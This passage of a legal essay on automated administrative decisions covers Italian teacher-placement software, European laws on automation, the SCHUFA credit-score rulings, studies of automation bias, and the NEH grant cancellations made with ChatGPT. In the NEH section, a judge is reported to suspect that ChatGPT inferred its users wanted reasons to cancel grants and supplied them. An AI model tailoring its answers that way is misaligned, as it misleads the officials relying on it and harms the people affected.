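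Read strictly, the requirement that an algorithm be knowable therefore rules out most learned models as decision-makers, because a procedure that nobody can understand is invalid for that reason alone. A passage in the December judgment is more flexible, requiring the agency to explain the program's instructions and operation as far as they can be reconstructed. An agency could argue that disclosing the training data, the goal and the test results is enough. But a teacher could learn from this how the ministry built the model without learning why she was sent to another province.

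Other European authorities have favoured the strict view. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes a 2020 ruling of the Hague District Court on a Dutch government system. The court cited an official opinion that an agency cannot properly justify actions based even partly on a self-learning system, because the people using the system do not understand why it finds a connection. The French lawyer Maximilien Lanna reaches a milder conclusion in Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), a chapter in which national experts analyse the same hypothetical refusal of a business grant. Lanna reads French law as allowing an agency to use a model it cannot explain, but only to support a human decision.

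One objection to the strict view is that nobody can inspect a human official's brain either. Courts test an official's stated reasons against the file, and they could do the same with reasons drafted by an AI model, even if those reasons do not describe what produced its output. This approach works fairly well for a claim that stands alone, such as the woman's request for help with her rent, because an official can adopt the reasons and a court can check them against her bank statements. It is poorly suited to placing teachers, since each placement depends on how the system treated everybody else. A model could produce a plausible reason for every posting and still have applied different standards to two teachers with the same points.

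### Germany, Finland and Italy legislate

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An automated output can therefore be a legal decision even if no official has considered the case. The section would not cover a statute under which an officer "may" pay rent support, because "may" gives the officer discretion.

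The German rule is narrower than the Italian one. In December 2019, the Consiglio di Stato said it saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, finds that agencies increasingly exercise discretion in advance, through the design of their systems. The German rule does not allow this for fully automated acts. The rule is also easy to avoid, because it does not apply once an official takes part, even if the official does little more than sign.

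It also does not settle whether a particular output is an administrative act. The German experts in Zußner and Wang's chapter consider an applicant who sees a message on her screen saying that she is not eligible for the grant. The message could be a binding refusal or just information about a likely result. An objection is admissible only against a binding act, so she faces much the same uncertainty as Pintarich did with his letter.

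Estonia has a similar restriction. De Bellis explains in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that an Estonian authority may issue an order automatically only if software can verify every condition for issuing it.

Finland's rules on automated decisions, in force since May 2023, grew out of a concern about officials' personal responsibility. Section 118 of the Finnish Constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, and they may face prosecution or a claim for damages. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had objected to proposals for automated decisions partly because it was unclear which official would be responsible when none had handled the case. The amended Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority automate a case only if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the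 parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, which excludes a learned model as the decision-maker. The authority must also formally decide to put the system into use, so the people who wrote the rules and approved the system can be held responsible. The authority may not use software to decide a request to correct an automated decision.

Robodebt exposed a weakness that this addresses better than a rule about each case would. If officials design an unlawful calculation and apply it to 433,000 people, the most useful person to hold responsible is whoever approved it. It may still be hard to prove that one official was at fault when several teams contributed to a system.

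In September 2025 Italy passed Law 132, the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which directs public bodies to use artificial intelligence to work faster and better, while ensuring that people can know how it works and that its use is traceable. Under Article 14 the technology may only support official decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for them. Galetta and D'Ancona see this as confirming a traditional view of technology as serving human officials. The rules are stricter for courts, where only the judge may interpret the law, assess the evidence and make the ruling.

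Law 132 takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce an output from the data they receive. The program that placed the teachers followed steps that people had written, so it probably falls outside the definition. If so, conventional software may still produce the final result in a standardised procedure under the 2019 judgments, as long as somebody can check it, while Law 132 allows a learned model only to assist a person.

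That division is sensible, but making one person solely responsible has a drawback. An official who receives a model's recommendation with no explanation can accept it and take the blame for a mistake nobody could have seen, or reject it and redo the work. The law will protect claimants only if agencies give their officials the time and information to disagree with the model.

Much will also depend on what counts as assistance. In a 2025 judgment quoted in Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025), the Consiglio di Stato distinguished algorithmic decisions from the use of algorithms that only assist, leaving the decision strictly to a human. An agency therefore has a reason to describe its system as assistance. Courts would have to ask how often officials depart from the system's output and what they look at before agreeing with it.

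Courts in other countries have developed two of the Italian principles further. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court held that Estonia's forestry authority remained responsible for the legality and reasoning of its felling permits even if a computer program had proposed them. The authority had not used AI, so the statement did not decide the cases. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. Civio had not claimed the subsidy, so the ruling goes further than the Italian cases, in which teachers could obtain an explanation because the algorithm had affected them. It lets outsiders look for faults that the people affected may never suspect.

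### The algorithm for substitute teachers

Italian teachers are still suing over placement software, but the argument has changed. Since 2022 the ministry has used a fully computerised procedure to fill temporary posts. Applicants list the schools they would accept, and the program works down the rankings in several rounds as posts become available. A teacher in the province of Chieti got no post in her round because the only free ones were at schools she had not listed. Schools on her list had vacancies in the next round, but the program had treated her as having dropped out and gave those posts to teachers with fewer points.

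A court of first instance held the procedure unlawful. Because the school year had ended, the court could not give the teacher the post, so it awarded her compensation based on the ranking points she would have earned. Courts in Turin and Catanzaro also found the mechanism unlawful, while those in Venice, Asti, Messina and Rome thought it a reasonable way to fill posts quickly. Navilli (2025) concluded in *The assignment of positions in the provincial rankings for substitutions* that the algorithm followed the ministry's order correctly.

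The appeal court in L'Aquila referred the question to Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione. *Sentenza 18156/2026* (2026), published in June, treated the ministry's order as a regulation and held that, under its unequivocal wording, a teacher who leaves a school off her list gives up only that school. The judges thought this reasonable because it stops disappointed applicants from reopening the process over posts they never asked for. The clause does not by itself justify passing over the Chieti teacher for a school she did list.

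Everyone in this dispute knew what the program did and could argue about whether the ministry's order permitted it, as the Consiglio di Stato had wanted in 2019. But knowing the rule did not make it fair, and the courts took almost four years to settle what the order meant. Meanwhile, the ministry began to change the rule. In December 2025 the national advisory council on schools welcomed a draft order that would let teachers who get nothing in one round take part in later ones (CSPI, 2025).

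## A credit score treated as the decision: SCHUFA

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal information, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 22 is the source of the principle, adopted by Italy's Consiglio di Stato, that an algorithm must not be the sole basis of a decision. It binds private firms as well as public bodies.

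Article 22 therefore has three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

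These rules are easiest to apply when the same organisation runs the software and makes the decision, but in consumer lending, two firms often share these tasks.

### A loan refused on a score of 85.96%

In July 2018 a German woman, whom the courts call OQ, applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. TeamBank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, for a score, which predicts a person's behaviour from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA gave her 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, though a layperson might think it a good score. SCHUFA had no record of OQ missing a payment, and she had met her mortgage commitments. The score came from a model built for this loan product, which attracts riskier borrowers than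 ordinary bank loans.

OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase some data that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

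In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, C-634/21), the CJEU considered the three conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges reasoned that the word was broad enough to include a calculated credit score, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. The second condition was clearly met, because a program had produced the score. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

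Their main reason was that OQ would otherwise have been unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to give this information, and the bank could not give it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German litigation, calls the earlier position "organised irresponsibility", with the bank and SCHUFA each sending the customer to the other.

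### A decision without a conclusion

SCHUFA had no power to grant or refuse the loan, and none of its employees had reached a conclusion about OQ, so it had made no decision under the majority's test in *Pintarich*. The CJEU, however, did not ask what anyone at SCHUFA or TeamBank had been thinking, and the lack of human involvement helped bring the score within the protection of Article 22.

The Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a statutory power to waive a debt, while the CJEU had to determine who could claim the protection of a statute about automation. A broad meaning of "decision" is easier to justify in the CJEU case, because it gives OQ a right to an explanation without giving her the loan.

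The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human sign-off at the end. If a bank clerk signs every refusal that follows a low score, the bank can argue that its own decision is not "solely" automated. But the score itself still counts as a decision, because a program calculated it and the bank drew strongly on it.

One objection is that the CJEU replaced the legislation's word "solely" with the weaker "strongly". The judges could reply that the score itself was entirely automated, and that the lender's reliance mattered only to whether the score had a significant effect. That reading is coherent, but it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on its customers' conduct, because the same score is a decision if a lender treats it as conclusive but only information if a lender gives it little weight.

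The ruling also creates a practical problem for the right to human intervention. If SCHUFA made the decision, the person who reviews it might be a SCHUFA employee, who cannot grant the loan and may know nothing about the applicant beyond what is in the agency's database. Someone at the bank could consider her payslips and mortgage record. The ruling requires SCHUFA to explain the score because it has the information to do so, but the lender still has to review the loan application for the review to be useful.

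### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no threshold for reliance, and a high refusal rate does not prove that a bank relied on the score. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 970 of them. If its staff would have refused 950 of those 970 anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed only 20 outcomes. If they would have refused only 400, the score changed 570. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the bank would have done without the score, and a rejected customer has no access to that information.

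German courts disagreed on how to handle this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes several regional courts that made it easy for claimants. The Leipzig court thought an abstract risk that lenders would rely on the score was enough. The Bayreuth court presumed reliance because lenders pay for the scores and SCHUFA is central to the credit market. It held that SCHUFA had not rebutted the presumption, and thought it very unusual for a mass-market lender to accept someone with a negative SCHUFA result.

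The higher regional courts required claimants to prove specifically that the score had determined the outcome in their own case. The Munich court (OLG München, 2025) held that Article 22 does not protect people against someone merely calculating a probability value. Some courts also pointed out that German law requires lenders to consider income and assets. This is a weak reason to doubt that a lender relied on the score, because a duty to consider something does not prove that anyone considered it, as the cancelled Australian welfare payments showed.

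The higher court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) took an even stricter view in January 2026. According to the official headnote in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a claimant can stop automated scoring only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which concerned a score that took effect through a bank. The two rulings are compatible only if a bank that draws strongly on a score is not really acting on its own responsibility.

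The Wiesbaden court ruled on OQ's own case in late 2025. According to PPC Land, TeamBank had confirmed that it requested the special score for every application, but argued that it also considered income and existing debts. The judges held that the bank's reliance on the score was sufficient even if other factors had affected the outcome. They reasoned that a lender that uses a custom model because the standard scores do not predict well enough will give its score considerable weight. This was a sensible way to handle the problem of proof, because it used evidence about how the bank had designed its process and did not require OQ to show how the bank had reached one refusal. This reasoning will not help customers of lenders that use SCHUFA's standard scores.

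### What an explanation has to contain

By then the CJEU had also ruled on what a person in OQ's position can ask for. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough.

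In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The applicant, CK, must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

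Suppose the agency told CK that she would have passed if she had lived in another district. She would know that her address was the reason she didn't get the contract, and she could argue that this was unfair or that the agency had the wrong address. The agency could produce this kind of explanation even for a learned model that nobody fully understands, by changing one piece of data at a time and rerunning the model. An agency using such a model would find it much harder to meet the Consiglio di Stato's requirement that it translate its algorithm into a legal rule.

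But CK would learn less from this explanation than from a rule. She would know that her address mattered, but not why, or whether the agency had treated her neighbours the same way. If several facts together caused the refusal, changing them one at a time could miss the combination. She also could not easily check whether the explanation was true, which mattered in her case because what the agency had told her conflicted with its actual assessment.

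An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule over a year. CK could have used these to check the calculation. The CJEU ruled that if a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. Review by an authority or court protects legitimate secrets without letting the firm judge its own claim to secrecy, but CK still depends on the reviewer having the expertise to examine the model.

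The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to OQ. SCHUFA has to tell her which of her data it used, rank the factors by their influence on her score, and explain how changes to those factors would alter the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk and whether data about her neighbourhood affected the score. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The judges were not convinced by SCHUFA's case for greater secrecy, partly because in April 2025 it had announced a new score that consumers could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria, whereas the old system could use more than 250 factors.

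The court ordered the Hessian authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority decide how. OQ had applied for the loan more than seven years earlier. The explanation could help her correct an error or challenge how SCHUFA had classified her, but the ruling did not require TeamBank to reconsider her application.

### Lightning and thunder

In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, made reliance on a score much easier to prove. It ruled on four claims against SCHUFA from the higher regional court in Dresden. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant who had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him in the previous year. When the same bank asked about him on different occasions, the stated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA's letter did not explain the differences.

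The judges held that if a refusal comes soon after SCHUFA sends a score, a court may presume that the score caused it. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Customers no longer need a bank's internal records to make their case. The presumption will probably cover most refusals by lenders that use SCHUFA, because a lender normally requests the score while considering the application. In practice, SCHUFA will have to show that the lender had other reasons. It can get that evidence more easily than the customer can, because the lender is its client.

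SCHUFA nevertheless presented the rulings as a victory. The Dresden court had ordered it to disclose how it weighted its criteria, but the Federal Court of Justice partly set those judgments aside. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that all four cases went back for a new hearing. The judges held that people can demand a deeper explanation only after a score has had a real effect on a contract, so someone who wants to know how SCHUFA calculates their score before applying for a flat has no such right.

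Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage already done. This is a persuasive criticism of the policy, because an applicant who finds a mistake in advance can avoid the refusal. But the result follows fairly naturally from the CJEU's approach. If a score becomes a decision only when a lender draws strongly on it, a score no lender has used is not yet a decision, and the special right to an explanation of automated decisions does not apply. People can still ask to see the data SCHUFA holds about them. SCHUFA's new score may also reduce the problem, although Hubrig doubts that its twelve criteria are as transparent as the company claims.

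Some German courts have also awarded compensation. PayTechLaw reports awards of €1,000 in Bamberg and €3,000 in Bayreuth, both of which SCHUFA planned to appeal. According to the headnote of the Bayreuth judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a collection of Bavarian rulings, feeling powerless because of opaque automated processing can justify damages. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score.

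When PayTechLaw reviewed the cases, claimants had sued only SCHUFA, not the lenders. A lender does not automatically break the law by using a score that the agency calculated unlawfully. But PayTechLaw warns that a lender that rejects everyone below a certain score risks falling under Article 22, and should then inform applicants and give them a way to complain.

### Rewriting Article 22

The CJEU did not decide whether the German statute on scoring gave SCHUFA a valid legal basis for automated decisions, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did. Legislators have since added a scoring provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, to supply such a basis. It came into force on 20 November 2026. The main argument in Germany may therefore shift from whether SCHUFA made a decision to whether it met the conditions for making one.

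The European Commission proposed a broader change in November 2025. Its draft of Article 22 lists the circumstances in which an organisation may make automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. These circumstances are much the same as the existing exceptions. Under the draft, an automated decision can also be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then automate its loan decisions without first showing that its staff could not handle them. The benefit to SCHUFA would be less clear, because it has no loan contract with the applicant. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

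The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act drops the general ban on significant automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must instead tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

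If no human was meaningfully involved in refusing OQ's loan, the refusal would still be a decision under the British Act, unlike under *Pintarich*, and would give her rights. The word "meaningful" should exclude a clerk who signs refusals without reading them and assessors who cannot override their software, like those in Australian aged care. But the British test focuses on what the reviewer did, which the lender knows and the applicant does not. A lender could produce as evidence a policy that tells staff to consider every file and a record of somebody clicking "approve". The CJEU's test is less vulnerable to this because it also depends on how the score affects outcomes. British courts may consider that ruling, but it does not bind them because the CJEU made it after the United Kingdom left the EU.

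### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

The European safeguards and the British test both assume that a person who reviews an automated result can improve it. In recent research with AI models, reviewers missed errors, as they did in the older experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy and the others about 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors reduced accuracy only on the three flawed cases,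 they reduced it there by about 28 points.

The doctors had relevant expertise, training in the weaknesses of AI and the freedom to reject any recommendation, so they would easily have met most legal definitions of a meaningful reviewer. But the sample was small, and diagnosing written cases under time pressure differs from reviewing a loan. The planted errors were also far more frequent than a good system's errors would be. This does not necessarily make the result too pessimistic, because people may pay less attention when a system is nearly always right.

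Reviewers did better in a child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The errors were not assigned at random, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled trial in that respect, but it comes from people doing their normal work with real consequences.

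The difference may be partly due to what the reviewers knew. The staff in Allegheny County could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. A bank employee who could see OQ's income and mortgage history could have noticed that "high risk" was a strange description of her. A reviewer who sees only a score of 85.96% has nothing to compare it with. A rule that requires human review therefore needs to guarantee reviewers access to independent information, enough time to use it, and the authority to change the result.

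The law could also require better evidence that review works. A lender could occasionally insert files with deliberately wrong scores, count how many its reviewers corrected, and cancel any resulting refusals. This would show whether reviewers notice errors, which signatures and a high rate of agreement with the software cannot show. A court would then not have to rely on a clerk's memory of what they were thinking when they approved a refusal.

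## Grants cancelled with a chatbot's help: the US humanities endowment

Officials who approve a computer's output without examining it rarely leave proof that they did so. But in an American lawsuit over cancelled grants, the court obtained the question put to the chatbot, its answers, and sworn testimony from the people who used those answers.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and public education. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York, McMahon (2026), ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important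 facts.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

By statute, the NEH's chairperson awards grants, normally after a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Expert panels and staff assess the applications first. One senior official could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in about two decades, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

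In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a term for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants.

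Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". For each grant that the staff had rated not applicable, he then gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

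ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, recordings of old Boston Pops concerts, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". The wording of the question may be enough to explain the results, because almost any project about history or culture relates "at all" to some group of people.

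Fox was checking grants that the staff had rated not applicable, so each "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted a staff rating. He could have treated each disagreement as a sign that one of the ratings was wrong, and looked at the application. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

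Fox copied the explanations into lists that also included the staff's ratings. The DOGE team put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and marked 1,057 as related to DEI. The other 400 or so were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from that period survived, including projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection, and in many cases the chatbot may only have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

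### A signature typed by somebody else

The DOGE team presented its lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a project should keep its money if the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the cancellation notices, sent them from an address outside the NEH, and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. In one version, they told recipients that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar who received it could not have worked out why her grant was cancelled or what to dispute.

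McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not accept this. McDonald could not explain why some grants had been kept when similar ones were cancelled, and he could not overrule the DOGE team when he disagreed with it. She called his name on the notices "a fig leaf". The NEH's own director of research programs had written that the cancellations were "not an agency decision".

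Pintarich's tax letter also carried the name of an official who had not written it. But the majority in that case asked whether anybody had reached a conclusion, while McMahon asked who had controlled the outcome. McDonald had reached a conclusion about some of the grants, but the opposite conclusion was sent out in his name. Like the Australian aged-care assessors' opinions, his could not change the result.

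The Carltona principle could not have helped the government either, even if American law had adopted it. Fox and Cavanaugh did not really work under McDonald's authority, since he needed their agreement to save a grant.

### Authority, speech and the chatbot

McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds, and ChatGPT played a different part in each.

Statutory authority was the ground that had least to do with the chatbot. On this ground, the result would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and never opened ChatGPT. Congress gave power over the grants to the NEH's chairperson and gave DOGE none. The president's orders could not give DOGE that power, because an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. In any case, those orders told agency heads to make the decisions and DOGE to advise them. Government lawyers had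 told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

The second ground was freedom of speech. The US government may choose what to say for itself, but NEH grants pay for other people's work, and the First Amendment forbids the government to withdraw that funding because it dislikes a viewpoint. Cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration was also unlawful. The prompt was evidence of viewpoint discrimination because it recorded the test that Fox had applied. The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers did not matter, because cancelling a grant for expressing a view about DEI would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified that view correctly.

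The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. In hundreds of cases the stated explanation was based on the race, sex, religion or similar characteristics of the people a project was about. For example, ChatGPT had linked a documentary to DEI because the film explored an event that affected "Black civil rights". Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop the chatbot from discriminating by race. He also agreed with its answer about the documentary, because the film was "focused on a singular race".

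The government suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that AI-generated classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when it adopts them as part of its official actions.

This is a rule of attribution, and it applies without a special provision on computer decisions. It resembles the Italian ruling that an office remains responsible for an algorithm it uses. But it does less than the Australian provisions, because it makes the government answer for the chatbot's output without making that output a valid exercise of the chairperson's power. McMahon did not hold that agencies may never use chatbots, or that an official must read every file.

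The rule will also be harder to use against software that gives less explanation for its output. ChatGPT wrote that a project was about Black or Jewish people, and Fox kept the spreadsheet. Suppose an agency instead used a model that gave each grant a score, and it gave lower scores to projects from certain universities with mostly Black students. The agency would still be responsible for the scores. But where a policy does not openly classify people by race, American constitutional law requires proof of a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect. The scores alone would not provide that proof.

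### A ruling that does not order payment

McMahon declared that the cancellations had no legal effect. The government must withdraw the notices, tell every affected recipient about the ruling, and not reallocate the money on the basis of the cancellations. The order covers the whole class of recipients, including those who did not sue.

The ruling does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. A federal statute sends most contractual claims for money against the government to the Court of Federal Claims, so a scholar may have to sue again there if the NEH reinstates her grant but does not pay it. *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court similarly blocked a freeze on other agencies' grants but said that the agencies could not be forced to pay them out.

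Nobody received damages or had to pay a penalty in the NEH case. The claimants had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities. They also asked for sanctions because officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to be deleted automatically. McMahon refused because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. She kept the power to enforce her order, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, lists the case as ongoing.

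### Who must hear, and who may ask

American law has its own doctrine about a decision-maker's thinking, which began with a dispute in the 1930s. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for firms trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, under a statute that required a "full hearing". The firms complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary's staff could take the evidence and analyse it for him, but he had to consider it himself before deciding.

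The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941. By then a lower court had allowed the firms to question the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said that this should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a ruling, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect. The protection for judges seems harder to justify now that some of them consult chatbots.

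In *Overton Park* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the US Supreme Court allowed for exceptions to the general rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision. If officials made formal findings when they decided, a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them. If they made none, questioning them may be the only way for a court to review the decision.

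An official who must hold a hearing breaks the 1936 rule if he reads neither the evidence nor the chatbot-drafted ruling he signs. But because of the 1941 ruling, the person who lost cannot simply ask whether the official read anything. She first needs strong evidence of misconduct, which will usually be in the agency's files. A chatbot makes her position worse because formal findings protect officials from such questions under *Overton Park*, and a chatbot can write findings for every case in seconds, even if no official has determined the facts.

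No statute required a hearing before the NEH cancelled a grant, so the rule from 1936 did not apply directly. The case still shows how much depends on obtaining evidence beyond the official documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as what it said was the full record. They did not show how anyone had chosen the grants and contained nothing about ChatGPT or DOGE's role. On the limited evidence available in 2025, McMahon had thought the claimants were unlikely to prove that DOGE acted without authority.

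In *Order* (2025), issued that December, McMahon found the record "far from complete" and said the government had not searched its files in good faith. She also told the government to search thoroughly and make four officials available for questioning, according to a later opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS-AHA-MLA Lawsuit Discovery Materials* records that the claimants' lawyers questioned Cavanaugh on 23 January 2026. The government also produced about 3,700 more documents. The argument about authority, which had looked weak a few months earlier, then succeeded.

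McMahon justified the wider search by citing a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Court said accepting contrived reasons would make judicial review an "empty ritual".

The government's carelessness helped the claimants. Its first record was obviously incomplete, and McDonald had written that the decision was not his. If he had replied "approved", and the DOGE team had attached ChatGPT's explanation to each notice, the government could have shown the court a reason and a signature for every grant. McMahon might then have had much less cause to allow the questioning.

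Unlike an official's thoughts, a chatbot's prompts and answers can be saved. A record for judicial review must include the material that the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, so it should include these prompts and answers. A judge can then read them without asking any official what they were thinking, though the agency may still claim that some of its internal advice is privileged. A saved answer does not prove that anybody read it, and a log showing that an official opened 300 files for two seconds each would come close to proving that the official did not read them.

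### Whether a machine's reasons count

Another American rule lets courts review an agency's explanation without having to examine the official's mind. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal statute on how agencies act, a court can set aside an action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. A reviewing court compares that explanation with the agency's file, and the agency cannot replace it with a better one after it is sued.

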